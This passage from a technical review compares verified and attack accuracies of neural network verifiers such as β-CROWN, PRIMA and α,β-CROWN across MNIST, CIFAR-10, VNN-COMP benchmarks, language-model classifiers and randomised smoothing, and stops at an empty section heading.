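| Network | Neurons | Layers | Training | Radius | Clean | Verified | Attack | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 400 | 2 | Adversarial, L1 penalty | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.26% | 90.97% | 2017–19 |
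| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 3 | Adversarial, L1 penalty | 0.1 | 99.04% | 92.79% | 95.90% | 2017–19 |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | about 4,800 | 3 | Adversarial | 0.3 | not listed | 70.5% | 76.5% | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 3 | Adversarial | 2/255 | 63.0% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 6,244 | 3 | Adversarial and standard mixed | 2/255 | not listed | 41.5% | 53.0% | 2021 |
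| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 3 | Adversarial | 2/255 | not listed | 46.5% | 65.0% | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 6 | Adversarial | 2/255 | 63.1% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 2021 |

The CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A has exactly as many neurons as a design that Tjeng and colleagues used, so the size of CNN-A-Adv is inferred from the MNIST version of that design, which has 4,804 neurons. The three CNN-A and CNN-B rows are based on 200 images each, with a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. The two ConvSmall and ConvBig rows are based on 1,000 images each.

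ConvBig has the smallest gap relative to its size. Only 3.4% of its images were neither verified nor successfully attacked, compared with 18.5% for CNN-B-Adv, although ConvBig has nearly four times as many neurons. This may be partly because ConvBig is a weaker classifier. CNN-B-Adv withstood attack on 65.0% of its images, slightly more than ConvBig classified correctly without an attack. *PRIMA* notes that adversarial training reduces accuracy and makes networks easier to certify, and ConvBig may have traded away more accuracy in this way than CNN-B-Adv.

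Better attacks also account for much of ConvBig's small gap. In *PRIMA*, 613 of the first 1,000 test images survived attack, and the best of the three verifiers compared, an early version of β-CROWN, proved 493 robust, leaving 120 undecided. In *Beta-CROWN*, the corresponding figures are 550 and 516, leaving 34 undecided. Of the 86 images no longer in doubt, the attack refuted 63 and the verifier proved only 23 robust.

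All the CIFAR-10 figures are for a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual attack radius. At 8/255, Xiao and colleagues verified their adversarially trained network's robustness on fewer than a quarter of the images that survived attack. Their mixed-integer verifier dates from 2018, though, and a current one would probably verify more.

### Closing the gap on the SDP-FO networks

Dathathri and colleagues' verifier, SDP-FO, uses semidefinite programming, which can give tighter bounds than linear relaxations because it also constrains products of neuron values. Its main drawback is that it is slow. *Beta-CROWN* reports that SDP-FO needed two to three hours on a GPU to compare the correct class with one other class, so checking 200 images against every other class would take about 5,400 GPU hours.

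Seven of their networks became a standard test for later verifiers. The easiest way to compare the verifiers is to start from plain CROWN, which computes one bound without branching, and ask how much of the distance to attack accuracy each one covered:

$$\text{gap closed} \;=\; \frac{\text{verified accuracy} - \text{CROWN's verified accuracy}}{\text{attack accuracy} - \text{CROWN's verified accuracy}}.$$

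The verified accuracies below are from *Beta-CROWN*, with the share of the gap closed in brackets. A share of 100% would mean that the verifier had proved every image that survived the attack. The names ending in 4 belong to separate networks with the same architecture.

| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv, 0.3 | 1.0% | 43.4% (56%) | 44.5% (58%) | 70.5% (92%) | 76.5% |
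| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 2/255 | 35.5% | 39.6% (28%) | 41.5% (41%) | 44.0% (59%) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4, 2/255 | 41.5% | 40.0% (none) | 45.0% (44%) | 46.0% (56%) | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix, 2/255 | 23.5% | 39.6% (55%) | 37.5% (47%) | 41.5% (61%) | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4, 2/255 | 38.0% | 47.8% (50%) | 48.5% (54%) | 50.5% (64%) | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 21.5% | 32.8% (26%) | 38.0% (38%) | 46.5% (57%) | 65.0% |
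| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4, 2/255 | 43.5% | 46.0% (13%) | 53.5% (50%) | 54.0% (53%) | 63.5% |

β-CROWN closed nearly all of the gap on the MNIST network and between 53% and 64% of it on the CIFAR-10 networks. It averaged 21 seconds per image on the MNIST network, compared with more than 20 hours for SDP-FO.

The SDP-FO percentages are only roughly comparable with the others, because *Beta-CROWN* copied them from the original paper instead of rerunning SDP-FO. They must come from a different set of images, since 43.4% of 200 is not a whole number. The difference in images may be why SDP-FO appears to do worse than plain CROWN on CNN-A-Adv-4, although *Beta-CROWN* also mentions that SDP-FO sometimes fails to converge.

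The order of PRIMA and β-CROWN is also less certain than it looks in the table. *PRIMA* reports that, of 100 images CNN-A-Mix classified correctly, PRIMA verified 57 and β-CROWN 43. *Beta-CROWN* reports the opposite order, with 41.5% for β-CROWN and 37.5% for PRIMA, on 200 images that include misclassified ones. *PRIMA* ran β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier, and each paper used an early version of the other's software, which may have made the other tool look worse.

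β-CROWN verified more images than PRIMA on CNN-B-Adv in both papers. The difference was only three images out of 100 in *PRIMA* but 8.5 percentage points in *Beta-CROWN*.

Adversarial examples that PGD missed may account for some of the remaining gap. At a radius of 0.3, Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks from certified training and found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for 3.1% and 4.4% of all test images. PGD missed them most often when an image's critical radius was just below the radius being tested. The gap on the MNIST CNN-A-Adv network is 6.0 points, so missed adversarial examples could plausibly make up a large part of it. They are unlikely to explain the 18.5-point gap on CNN-B-Adv, since PGD missed adversarial examples for only 1.6% of images on a CIFAR-10 network from certified training at a radius of 2/255.

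### The same networks in 2026

In 2026, Davis and colleagues ran a recent version of α,β-CROWN on three of the seven networks, with 200 queries per network and a limit of 200 seconds per query (450 seconds for CNN-B-Adv). With the usual branching rule, FSB, it solved 141 queries (70.5%) on the MNIST network, 93 (46.5%) on CNN-B-Adv and 83 (41.5%) on CNN-A-Mix. These percentages are the same as the verified accuracies that β-CROWN reached in 2021. Lookahead branching made the proofs faster but did not increase their number.

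The counts are not necessarily verified accuracies, because Davis and colleagues define "solved" to include counterexamples as well as proofs. But their other figures limit how many counterexamples there can be:

| | MNIST CNN-A-Adv | CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in 2026 | 141 | 93 | 83 |
| Proved by branch and bound | 107 | 47 | 32 |
| Solved in other ways | 34 | 46 | 51 |
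| Proved by plain CROWN in 2021 | 2 | 43 | 47 |
| Most counterexamples possible | 32 | 3 | 4 |

The last row assumes that both papers used the same images and that the newer verifier could prove everything plain CROWN had proved. If so, the 2026 verified accuracy is at least 45.0% for CNN-B-Adv and 39.5% for CNN-A-Mix. Since all three totals match the 2021 figures exactly, the counts most likely contain no counterexamples.

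Verification methods for these networks have continued to develop since 2021. Davis and colleagues don't mention cutting planes, but they were testing branching rules, not trying to verify as many images as possible. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues also tested GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify, which add cuts or clipping to β-CROWN, on CNN-B-Adv. These methods tighten the bounds, so they should be able to close more of the gap than β-CROWN alone. The β-CROWN figures are therefore best treated as a minimum for what current verifiers can prove on these networks.

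In the table, branch and bound accounts for about three quarters of the solved queries on the MNIST network, half on CNN-B-Adv and less than 40% on CNN-A-Mix. Verified accuracy on the MNIST network would be at most 17% without it.

### Standard-trained networks

Tjeng and colleagues report no verified accuracy for a standard-trained network. They did test two very small standard-trained networks on MNIST, one with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and one with three, and computed the smallest perturbation that would make each network choose a given wrong class. On average, the best incomplete verifier could guarantee robustness only to perturbations less than half that size. A relaxation without branching would therefore miss much of the robustness of even these small networks.

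The clearest verified accuracies for standard-trained networks are for four fully connected MNIST classifiers, which *PRIMA* labels as naturally trained. *Beta-CROWN* tested the same four on 1,000 images each:

| Network | Neurons | Training | Radius | Clean | Verified | Attack | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 510 | Standard | 0.026 | 96.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% | 2021 |
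| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 810 | Standard | 0.026 | 94.7% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 2021 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200 | 1,010 | Standard | 0.015 | 97.2% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 2021 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 1,610 | Standard | 0.015 | 95.0% | 73.5% | 91.1% | 2021 |

These percentages are as high as many in the adversarial table, but the radii are much smaller. A radius of 0.026 is less than seven brightness steps and 0.015 is less than four, whereas the adversarially trained MNIST networks were tested at 0.1 and 0.3. The twelve standard-trained MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues studied had average critical radii between 0.027 and 0.068, so a typical standard-trained network would probably fail on most images at 0.1 and nearly all at 0.3.

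Plain CROWN verified between 16.0% and 29.2% of the images on the four networks. PRIMA raised this to between 42.8% and 69.0%, closing 39% to 65% of the gap to attack accuracy. β-CROWN, with the help of a mixed-integer solver, closed 69% to 79% of that gap. The attack accuracies are the same in both papers, so this time the whole improvement came from verifying more images.

Between 12.7% and 20.0% of the images still had neither a proof nor an adversarial example. That is a large share for networks with at most 1,610 neurons, since the same verifier left only 3.4% undecided on ConvBig. The architectures, datasets and radii all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone, but it is consistent with standard training leaving bounds loose.

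Verified accuracy also seems to fall with depth. With 100 neurons per layer, going from five layers to eight lowered accuracy under attack by 2.2 points and verified accuracy by 7.9. With 200 per layer, the deeper network had slightly higher accuracy under attack, but the accuracy β-CROWN could verify was 3.9 points lower. Two pairs of networks are weak evidence, but bounds that loosen from layer to layer would produce the same pattern.

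*Beta-CROWN* also lists a small convolutional MNIST network with a verified accuracy of 72.7% and an accuracy under attack of 73.2%, which determines its true robust accuracy to within 0.5 percentage points. The paper's table doesn't include the network's training method, so this result can't be counted as a success for either kind of training.

Verified accuracy also varies so widely among standard-trained MNIST networks that a single figure for all of them would mean very little. On Le and Cao's residual networks, the average share of images proved robust had already fallen to 22.3% at a radius of 0.008. The fully connected networks in the table were less accurate on clean images, yet on two of them β-CROWN proved more than 70% of the images robust at nearly twice that radius.

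Neither *PRIMA* nor *Beta-CROWN* gives a verified accuracy for a CIFAR-10 ReLU network that had only standard training. The closest network is CNN-A-Mix, which was trained on both unmodified images and adversarial examples. Bosman and colleagues tried a standard-trained residual network, but so many queries failed that they did not analyse the results further.

König's assessment of verifiers covers many more CIFAR-10 networks, though it doesn't separate them by training method. At a radius of 0.012, the three GPU verifiers together verified about 87% of the network-image pairs on MNIST but only 4% on CIFAR-10. The shares they left undecided were similar, at 7.7% on MNIST and 5.4% on CIFAR-10.

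In this collection, the low verified share on CIFAR-10 is mostly due to real adversarial examples. Better verifiers could not raise it above 9.5% at that radius, because at least 90.5% of the pairs have a known counterexample. A standard-trained network may be better or worse than the collection's average, but there is no reason to expect it to be more robust than networks trained to resist attacks.

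### The CORA benchmark

One competition benchmark, CORA, could be used to compare training methods directly. It has nine networks, each with seven layers of 250 neurons, and three of them had standard training. The benchmark shares its name with a verifier from the Technical University of Munich that can also train robust networks. It was already in use when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported on the previous competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

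In the 2026 competition, the benchmark had 180 queries. The best tools proved 25, found counterexamples for 127 and left 28 open. These totals combine networks trained by different methods, so they don't give a verified accuracy for the three standard-trained networks.

The totals don't narrow down the results for standard-trained networks much. If each network had the same number of queries, 60 of the 180 would be about standard-trained networks. Those 60 could include anywhere from none to all of the 25 proofs, so the proved share could be anything from 0% to 42%. At least seven of the counterexamples would have to be on standard-trained networks, since the other six networks would have only 120 queries between them. The 28 open queries could all belong to one training method or be spread over several.

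The six-hour cap that Ladner and colleagues describe allows an average of at most two minutes for each of the 180 queries. *Beta-CROWN* spent an average of 86 to 103 seconds per image on standard-trained networks of a similar size and still left many images undecided, so some of the 28 open queries might be solved with more time. But a breakdown by network would be more useful than a longer limit, because it would show whether the open queries are concentrated on the standard-trained networks.

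### Is the limit still 10,000 neurons and six layers?

An older survey estimated that networks not trained for verification could be verified only up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers. The neuron limit is out of date for adversarially trained networks. By 2021, β-CROWN had proved 51.6% of images robust on ConvBig, which has more than six times that many neurons, and 46.5% on CNN-B-Adv, which has 16,634. *PRIMA* also reports tight bounds for an adversarially trained self-driving network with 107,032 neurons in nine layers, but that network predicts a steering angle rather than a class, so it has no verified accuracy to compare.

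The estimate has barely been tested on standard-trained networks. The largest one in the table above has 1,610 neurons, and those in the CORA benchmark have about 1,750. These networks all have well below 10,000 neurons, although they have more than six layers. The competition also includes much larger image classifiers such as VGG-16, but solving a query about one image does not establish a verified accuracy.

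The estimate also treats size as the main obstacle, which the results above give little support for. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks of identical size, and one took 39 times as long to verify. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the largest had one of the smallest gaps. The number of unstable neurons would be a better basis for a limit than the total number. That number depends on the training method and the radius as well as the network's size, so a limit that holds for adversarially trained networks at 2/255 may not hold for standard-trained ones, or for the same networks at 8/255.

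## Where network size stops the verifier

A network's parameter count, the number of weights and biases that training adjusts, is a poor predictor of whether a verifier can handle it. The networks in the 2026 competition range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN decided all 18 queries about the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, but only 123 of 200 queries about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

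### Nine benchmarks compared

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. An open query is one that the verifier neither proved nor refuted in time.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
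| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| YOLO | unclear | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

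The competition report's size entry for YOLO nearly matches its entry for an unrelated benchmark and is probably a copying error.

The solved shares are not directly comparable, because some designers removed easy queries and others did not. For the transformers, they dropped every image that a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts could refute or that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. For the CIFAR-100 ResNets, they dropped images that plain CROWN could prove but kept some with known adversarial examples. The descriptions of VGG-16 and ACAS Xu mention no such filter. The table therefore shows that a network with 138 million parameters can be easy to verify and one with 70,000 can be hard, but not how much harder transformers are in general.

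### Networks with few inputs

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs. When researchers first verified them, the time per query ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and two other tools decided all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds.

Input splitting works well with so few inputs. Halving the range of each of $d$ inputs gives $2^d$ smaller boxes, which is 32 boxes for ACAS Xu but about $10^{925}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. With two inputs, halving each range ten times gives about a million boxes, each a thousandth as wide as the original. Smaller boxes narrow the intervals of all the neurons at once, however many neurons the network has.

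The largest two-level lattice networks have 67 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN's slowest proofs on these networks took only seven or eight seconds each. The parameter count is inflated because the designers rewrote a branching network as a fully connected one so that more tools could read it, which filled the weight matrices with zeros.

### One pixel or 150,528 input values

VGG-16 was an influential design for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. The number of inputs matters less than how many of them a query allows to change, and the VGG-16 queries allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to every input.

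A single pixel can affect only a small part of VGG-16, which has about 13.6 million ReLUs. Each neuron in the first layer depends on a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so one pixel influences at most 576 of the 3.2 million neurons in that layer. The affected region grows with depth, but the pixel reaches only about 3% of all the ReLUs, and the change is too small to switch most of those on or off. The neurons it doesn't reach have fixed outputs, which the verifier can compute by running the network once.

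The linear bounds show the same effect. CROWN's bound on the margin falls by $\epsilon \sum_i |a_i|$, where the sum covers only the inputs that may change. If all the coefficients $a_i$ were equal, changing all 150,528 inputs would lower the bound 50,176 times as much as changing the three colour values of one pixel. CROWN can therefore fail to verify changes to the whole image at a radius where it easily verifies changes to one pixel.

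α,β-CROWN's run times vary a great deal between the 18 queries. The three slowest took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds, while the others with a listed time took less than 30. The time limits added up to six hours, an average of 20 minutes per query, so the slowest three probably finished only a few minutes before their limit. They were also the ones that the other tools found hardest. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote mostly with an AI coding assistant, proved 16 of the 18, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved the 15 faster ones. The slow queries may be the ones that change the most pixels, but the competition report does not say which query is which.

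It also doesn't give the perturbation radii, which are probably very small for the queries that change every input. VGG-16 normally has standard training, and the standard-trained network at the bottom of RobustBench had no robust images at 8/255, so proofs for whole images at that radius would be very surprising.

The designers created the queries from a subset containing one image per category, and picked the pixels at random. Proving 18 out of 18 queries is not a verified accuracy for ImageNet. VGG-16 misclassifies roughly a quarter of ImageNet images, so its verified accuracy could not reach 100% at any radius. More importantly, a proof about one pixel doesn't cover an attacker who can change the others, so it can't count towards verified accuracy at a radius that applies to every input. Even if all 18 queries had used random images and the same radius, 18 successes would establish, with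 95% confidence, only that the verifier could prove at least 85% of such queries.

These proofs still show that current software can load a network of this size, compute bounds through all of its layers and finish within half an hour.

### Radius and unstable neurons

The MetaRoom networks are easy to verify mainly because the perturbations are tiny. The networks classify objects in a room, and for each query the verifier must decide whether the classification stays the same when the camera moves slightly. The movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The designers computed the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement and gave these ranges to the verifier. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of the 100 queries, although the networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs.

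A smaller radius helps partly by leaving fewer neurons unstable. A benchmark called Relusplitter isolates this factor by rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more unstable neurons. One way to do this is to replace a neuron whose input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, and which is therefore always active, with two neurons:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z) + 2.$$

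The equation holds for every $z$, so the network's outputs don't change. But both new neurons are unstable, and the triangle relaxation bounds each one separately. At $z = 2$, it allows the right-hand side to be as low as 1.5. A verifier has to split to recover the bound it had on the original neuron without splitting.

The 2026 version has 120 queries, some about original networks and some about rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN decided all of them, NeuralSAT 108 and PyRAT 94. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting, decided 52. The designers allowed three times as long for the rewritten networks, so a good branch-and-bound search can evidently cope with this kind of added instability if it has enough time. The totals combine both kinds of query, so we can't tell from them how much the rewriting alone slowed each tool.

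### Transformers and sign activations

A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but many other operations don't. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image classifiers, use attention, which computes how much each part of the input should influence each other part. It multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input to get each score, then uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

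Even a single product is hard to bound. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, the tightest convex lower bound on their product is

$$xy \;\ge\; \max(-x - y - 1,\; x + y - 1).$$

At $x = y = 0$, this gives −1 although the true product is 0. Splitting the range of $x$ at zero reduces the largest gap from 1 to 0.5, and splitting again reduces it to 0.25. The gap never disappears, so a verifier may need to split the same quantity many times. Softmax adds exponentials and a division, which have the same problem.

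The α,β-CROWN team designed the competition's transformers to be as manageable as possible. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation, which would add more products and divisions. They classify CIFAR-10 images, and every query uses a radius of 1/255. α,β-CROWN still could not resolve 77 of the 200 queries in 100 seconds each. Vibecheck proved 111 and PyRAT proved 70. ACT reported proofs of all 200, but there is good reason to doubt that count.

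The traffic-sign networks pose a different difficulty because their activation is the sign function, which outputs −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A ReLU's relaxation gap shrinks as its input interval narrows, but a sign neuron's gap can be as large as 2 however narrow the interval, because its output jumps at zero.

No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign queries, but at least 36 of them have a counterexample, so at most nine could have been proved. Each image was queried once at each of five radii from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness steps. If the results list the radii in ascending order, eight of the nine remaining queries are at the smallest radius, where counterexamples are hardest to find.

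### How the larger networks got their training

The ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers. The larger CIFAR-100 network has 19 convolutional layers and is almost identical to the standard ResNet-18. α,β-CROWN decided 80% of the CIFAR-100 queries and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet ones, which is impressive for networks this deep, given that easy images had been removed. But their designers used certified training with CROWN bounds, so the results belong with those for other networks trained to be verifiable.

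The two transformers were trained with PGD adversarial training, one at a radius of 2/255 and the other at 1/255. The second one's training also included an interval-bound loss with a weight of 0.01, so it was in small part certified training. Their clean accuracies are 59.78% and 62.21%, far below what standard training reaches on CIFAR-10.

This makes it hard to tell why α,β-CROWN did better on the ResNets than on the transformers. Both benchmarks exclude images that could be verified with simple bounds, and the CIFAR-100 ResNets have the same number of inputs as the transformers and more than 30 times as many parameters. Attention is one plausible reason, but the ResNets were also trained in a way that keeps bounds tight. Separating the two effects would require comparing a ResNet and a transformer trained the same way.

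YOLO networks find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. The competition uses a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts image features. Its designers combined adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the weights, which had made MNIST networks much faster to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 queries. The property is fairly undemanding. A query counts as proved if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence, even if other boxes are wrong or the network reports objects that aren't there.

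None of these results shows that a verifier can handle a large image classifier with standard training when every pixel may change by a useful amount. The VGG-16 queries come closest, but most of them either let only a few pixels change or, probably, use very small radii.

### Memory limits

A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. Standard implementations of bound propagation need all their data to fit on a single GPU, and the competition's GPUs had up to 24 GB. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried to relax this limit by dividing α,β-CROWN's data between two GPUs.

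The software stores three main kinds of data:

- the network's weights;
- the coefficients of the linear bounds that CROWN carries backwards through the layers;
- the slopes $\alpha$ that α-CROWN adjusts for the unstable neurons, in arrays called α tensors.

Their first method, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients, so each GPU does half of the calculation for a layer. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take about 4 GB, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU. But deeper networks need bounds on hidden neurons, and computing these with CROWN would require constant communication between the GPUs, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic instead. The final bounds stayed sound but became much looser with depth. On MNIST networks from an earlier competition, the bounds matched those from a single GPU almost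 exactly for the shallowest network, but differed by up to 5.6 for a deeper one and by up to 792 for the deepest, which is so loose that they would prove almost nothing.

The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix, assembles the full matrix just before it needs that layer and deletes it afterwards. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. For $d$ layers of equal width, $P$ GPUs and $C$ coefficient matrices in memory at once, peak memory relative to a single GPU is roughly

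$$\frac{d/P + 1 + C}{d + C}.$$

With $d = 4$, $P = 2$ and $C = 2$, the formula predicts a saving of 17%. The measured savings on wide, fully connected networks were 34% to 39%, and the paper attributes the difference to overheads that the formula leaves out.

These savings disappear once branch and bound starts. A verifier works on thousands of subproblems at once to keep the GPU busy, and each needs its own slopes. All the subproblems share the same weights, so the weights take up little of the total:

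| Network | Weights | Subproblems at once | Peak, one GPU | Peak per GPU, two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5 MB | 512 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5 MB | 4,096 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-large | 95 MB | none needed | 4,611 MB | 4,642 MB |

Dividing the weights slightly increased memory use in all three cases, because moving them between GPUs also takes memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the α tensors are the bottleneck. On the ResNet they took more than 4 GB, even though α-CROWN proved the query without any splits. The 95 MB given for that network's weights is inconsistent with the competition report, where 3.8 million parameters would take only about 15 MB, but the α tensors are much larger than either figure. One of the competition's transformers, with 0.3 MB of weights, needed about 1 GB for a search of only 78 subproblems.

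The size of the α tensors depends on the number of neurons, the number of quantities being bounded and the number of subproblems handled at once. A slope for each of VGG-16's 13.6 million ReLUs would take about 54 MB for one subproblem and one rival class, and 54 GB if the verifier handled all 999 rivals together. But only unstable neurons need slopes, so a query that perturbs one pixel needs far less memory.

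If the verifier runs out of memory on a small network, it can work on fewer subproblems at once, which mainly makes it slower. In the MNIST test, reducing the number of simultaneous subproblems from 4,096 to 512 cut peak memory by 86%. This no longer helps when a network is so large that even one subproblem doesn't fit in memory. The natural next step is to divide the α tensors between GPUs, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose but have not done. They tested only two GPUs, so it is unclear how well either method works with more.

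### Language models

A language model is harder to verify than a small transformer because it has far more layers and takes text as input. Text has no obvious equivalent of changing every pixel slightly, so researchers usually perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside the model.

In safeNLP, the competition's language benchmark, the verifier checks only a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its input. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into an embedding, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. A network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the sentence from these numbers, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting embeddings. The verifier checks whether the small network gives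 the right answer everywhere in that box.

α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 queries. It proved 418 and found counterexamples for 662, even though the networks had adversarial training. A counterexample here is a point in the box, and there may be no actual sentence with that embedding. A proof covers every rewording whose embedding lies in the box, but not rewordings that Sentence-BERT places outside it.

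Work on larger language models mostly uses incomplete methods. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models and notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. CORA represents the set of possible values at each layer as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape of the form

$$\{\, c + G\beta \;:\; -1 \le \beta_i \le 1 \,\},$$

where $c$ is its centre and the columns of $G$, called generators, are the directions in which it extends. A linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another. For a nonlinear layer, CORA uses a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to cover the error. If the final zonotope contains no unsafe output, the property is proved. Because two layers can depend on the same $\beta_i$, a zonotope keeps some of the cancellation that interval arithmetic loses.

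*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes as far as GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, using a variant called a polynomial zonotope. An attention score is a product of two input-dependent vectors, each with 768 numbers in the full model, so an exact representation could need about 590,000 generators for each score. The method instead bounds the product directly, which reduces the time to about one second per sample. The experiments cover 480 attention queries per setting, from five text samples, in the first two of the model's twelve layers. Another test uses three samples on GPT-2 medium, a larger version.

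These proofs concern attention inside the early layers. They don't establish that GPT-2's next word stays the same when its input changes, which would be the closest equivalent of a robust classification. The parameter count is again misleading, because most of those 124 million parameters are in the word embedding table or in layers the proofs don't cover. ZonoGPT (2026), from the developers of NeuralSAT, is another way of representing sets of values, intended for large GPT models. No large language model yet has a verified accuracy comparable to those for image classifiers.

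### Randomised smoothing

For classifiers at the scale of ImageNet, robustness certificates come mainly from randomised smoothing, which doesn't analyse the network's layers. It builds a new classifier from an existing one. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies with random noise added, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

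Write $f$ for the original network and $\eta$ for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ for which } \Pr\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big) \text{ is highest.}$$

Suppose the network returns class A on noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, where $p_A$ is greater than one half. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the noise is centred on a new point, but for small $r$ the old and new noise distributions overlap heavily. In the worst possible case, the probability of class A falls to

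$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

so class A is certain to remain the most common answer within that distance. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the certified radius is 0.64. With $p_A = 0.99$, it is 1.16.

The proof uses only the answers of $f$, so it works for any architecture and any number of parameters. The computation goes into estimating $p_A$, which may take 100,000 runs of the network per image. Because the estimate comes from random samples, the certificate holds only with high probability, typically 99.9%. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the largest certifiable radius at that confidence is about $3.8\sigma$.

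Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. Both figures include only images that were also classified correctly. Later methods may have exceeded 71%.

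These percentages can't be compared directly with the verified accuracies from branch and bound, because the radius measures something different. Smoothing with Gaussian noise limits the Euclidean distance, also called the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The radii elsewhere in this literature usually limit the largest change to any single value, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If every one of an ImageNet image's 150,528 values changes by $\epsilon$, the Euclidean distance is

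$$\epsilon\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,\epsilon.$$

A Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore covers changing every value by only 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step. But it also covers changing a single value by 127 steps, which a proof at 2/255 does not cover.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. The network may have an adversarial example very close to an image that the smoothed classifier provably gets right, because one wrong answer among thousands of noisy copies does not change the vote. Smoothing thus gives ImageNet users a classifier with guarantees, although each prediction requires running the network many times, but it leaves the original network's verified accuracy unknown.

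## How a claimed proof can be wrong

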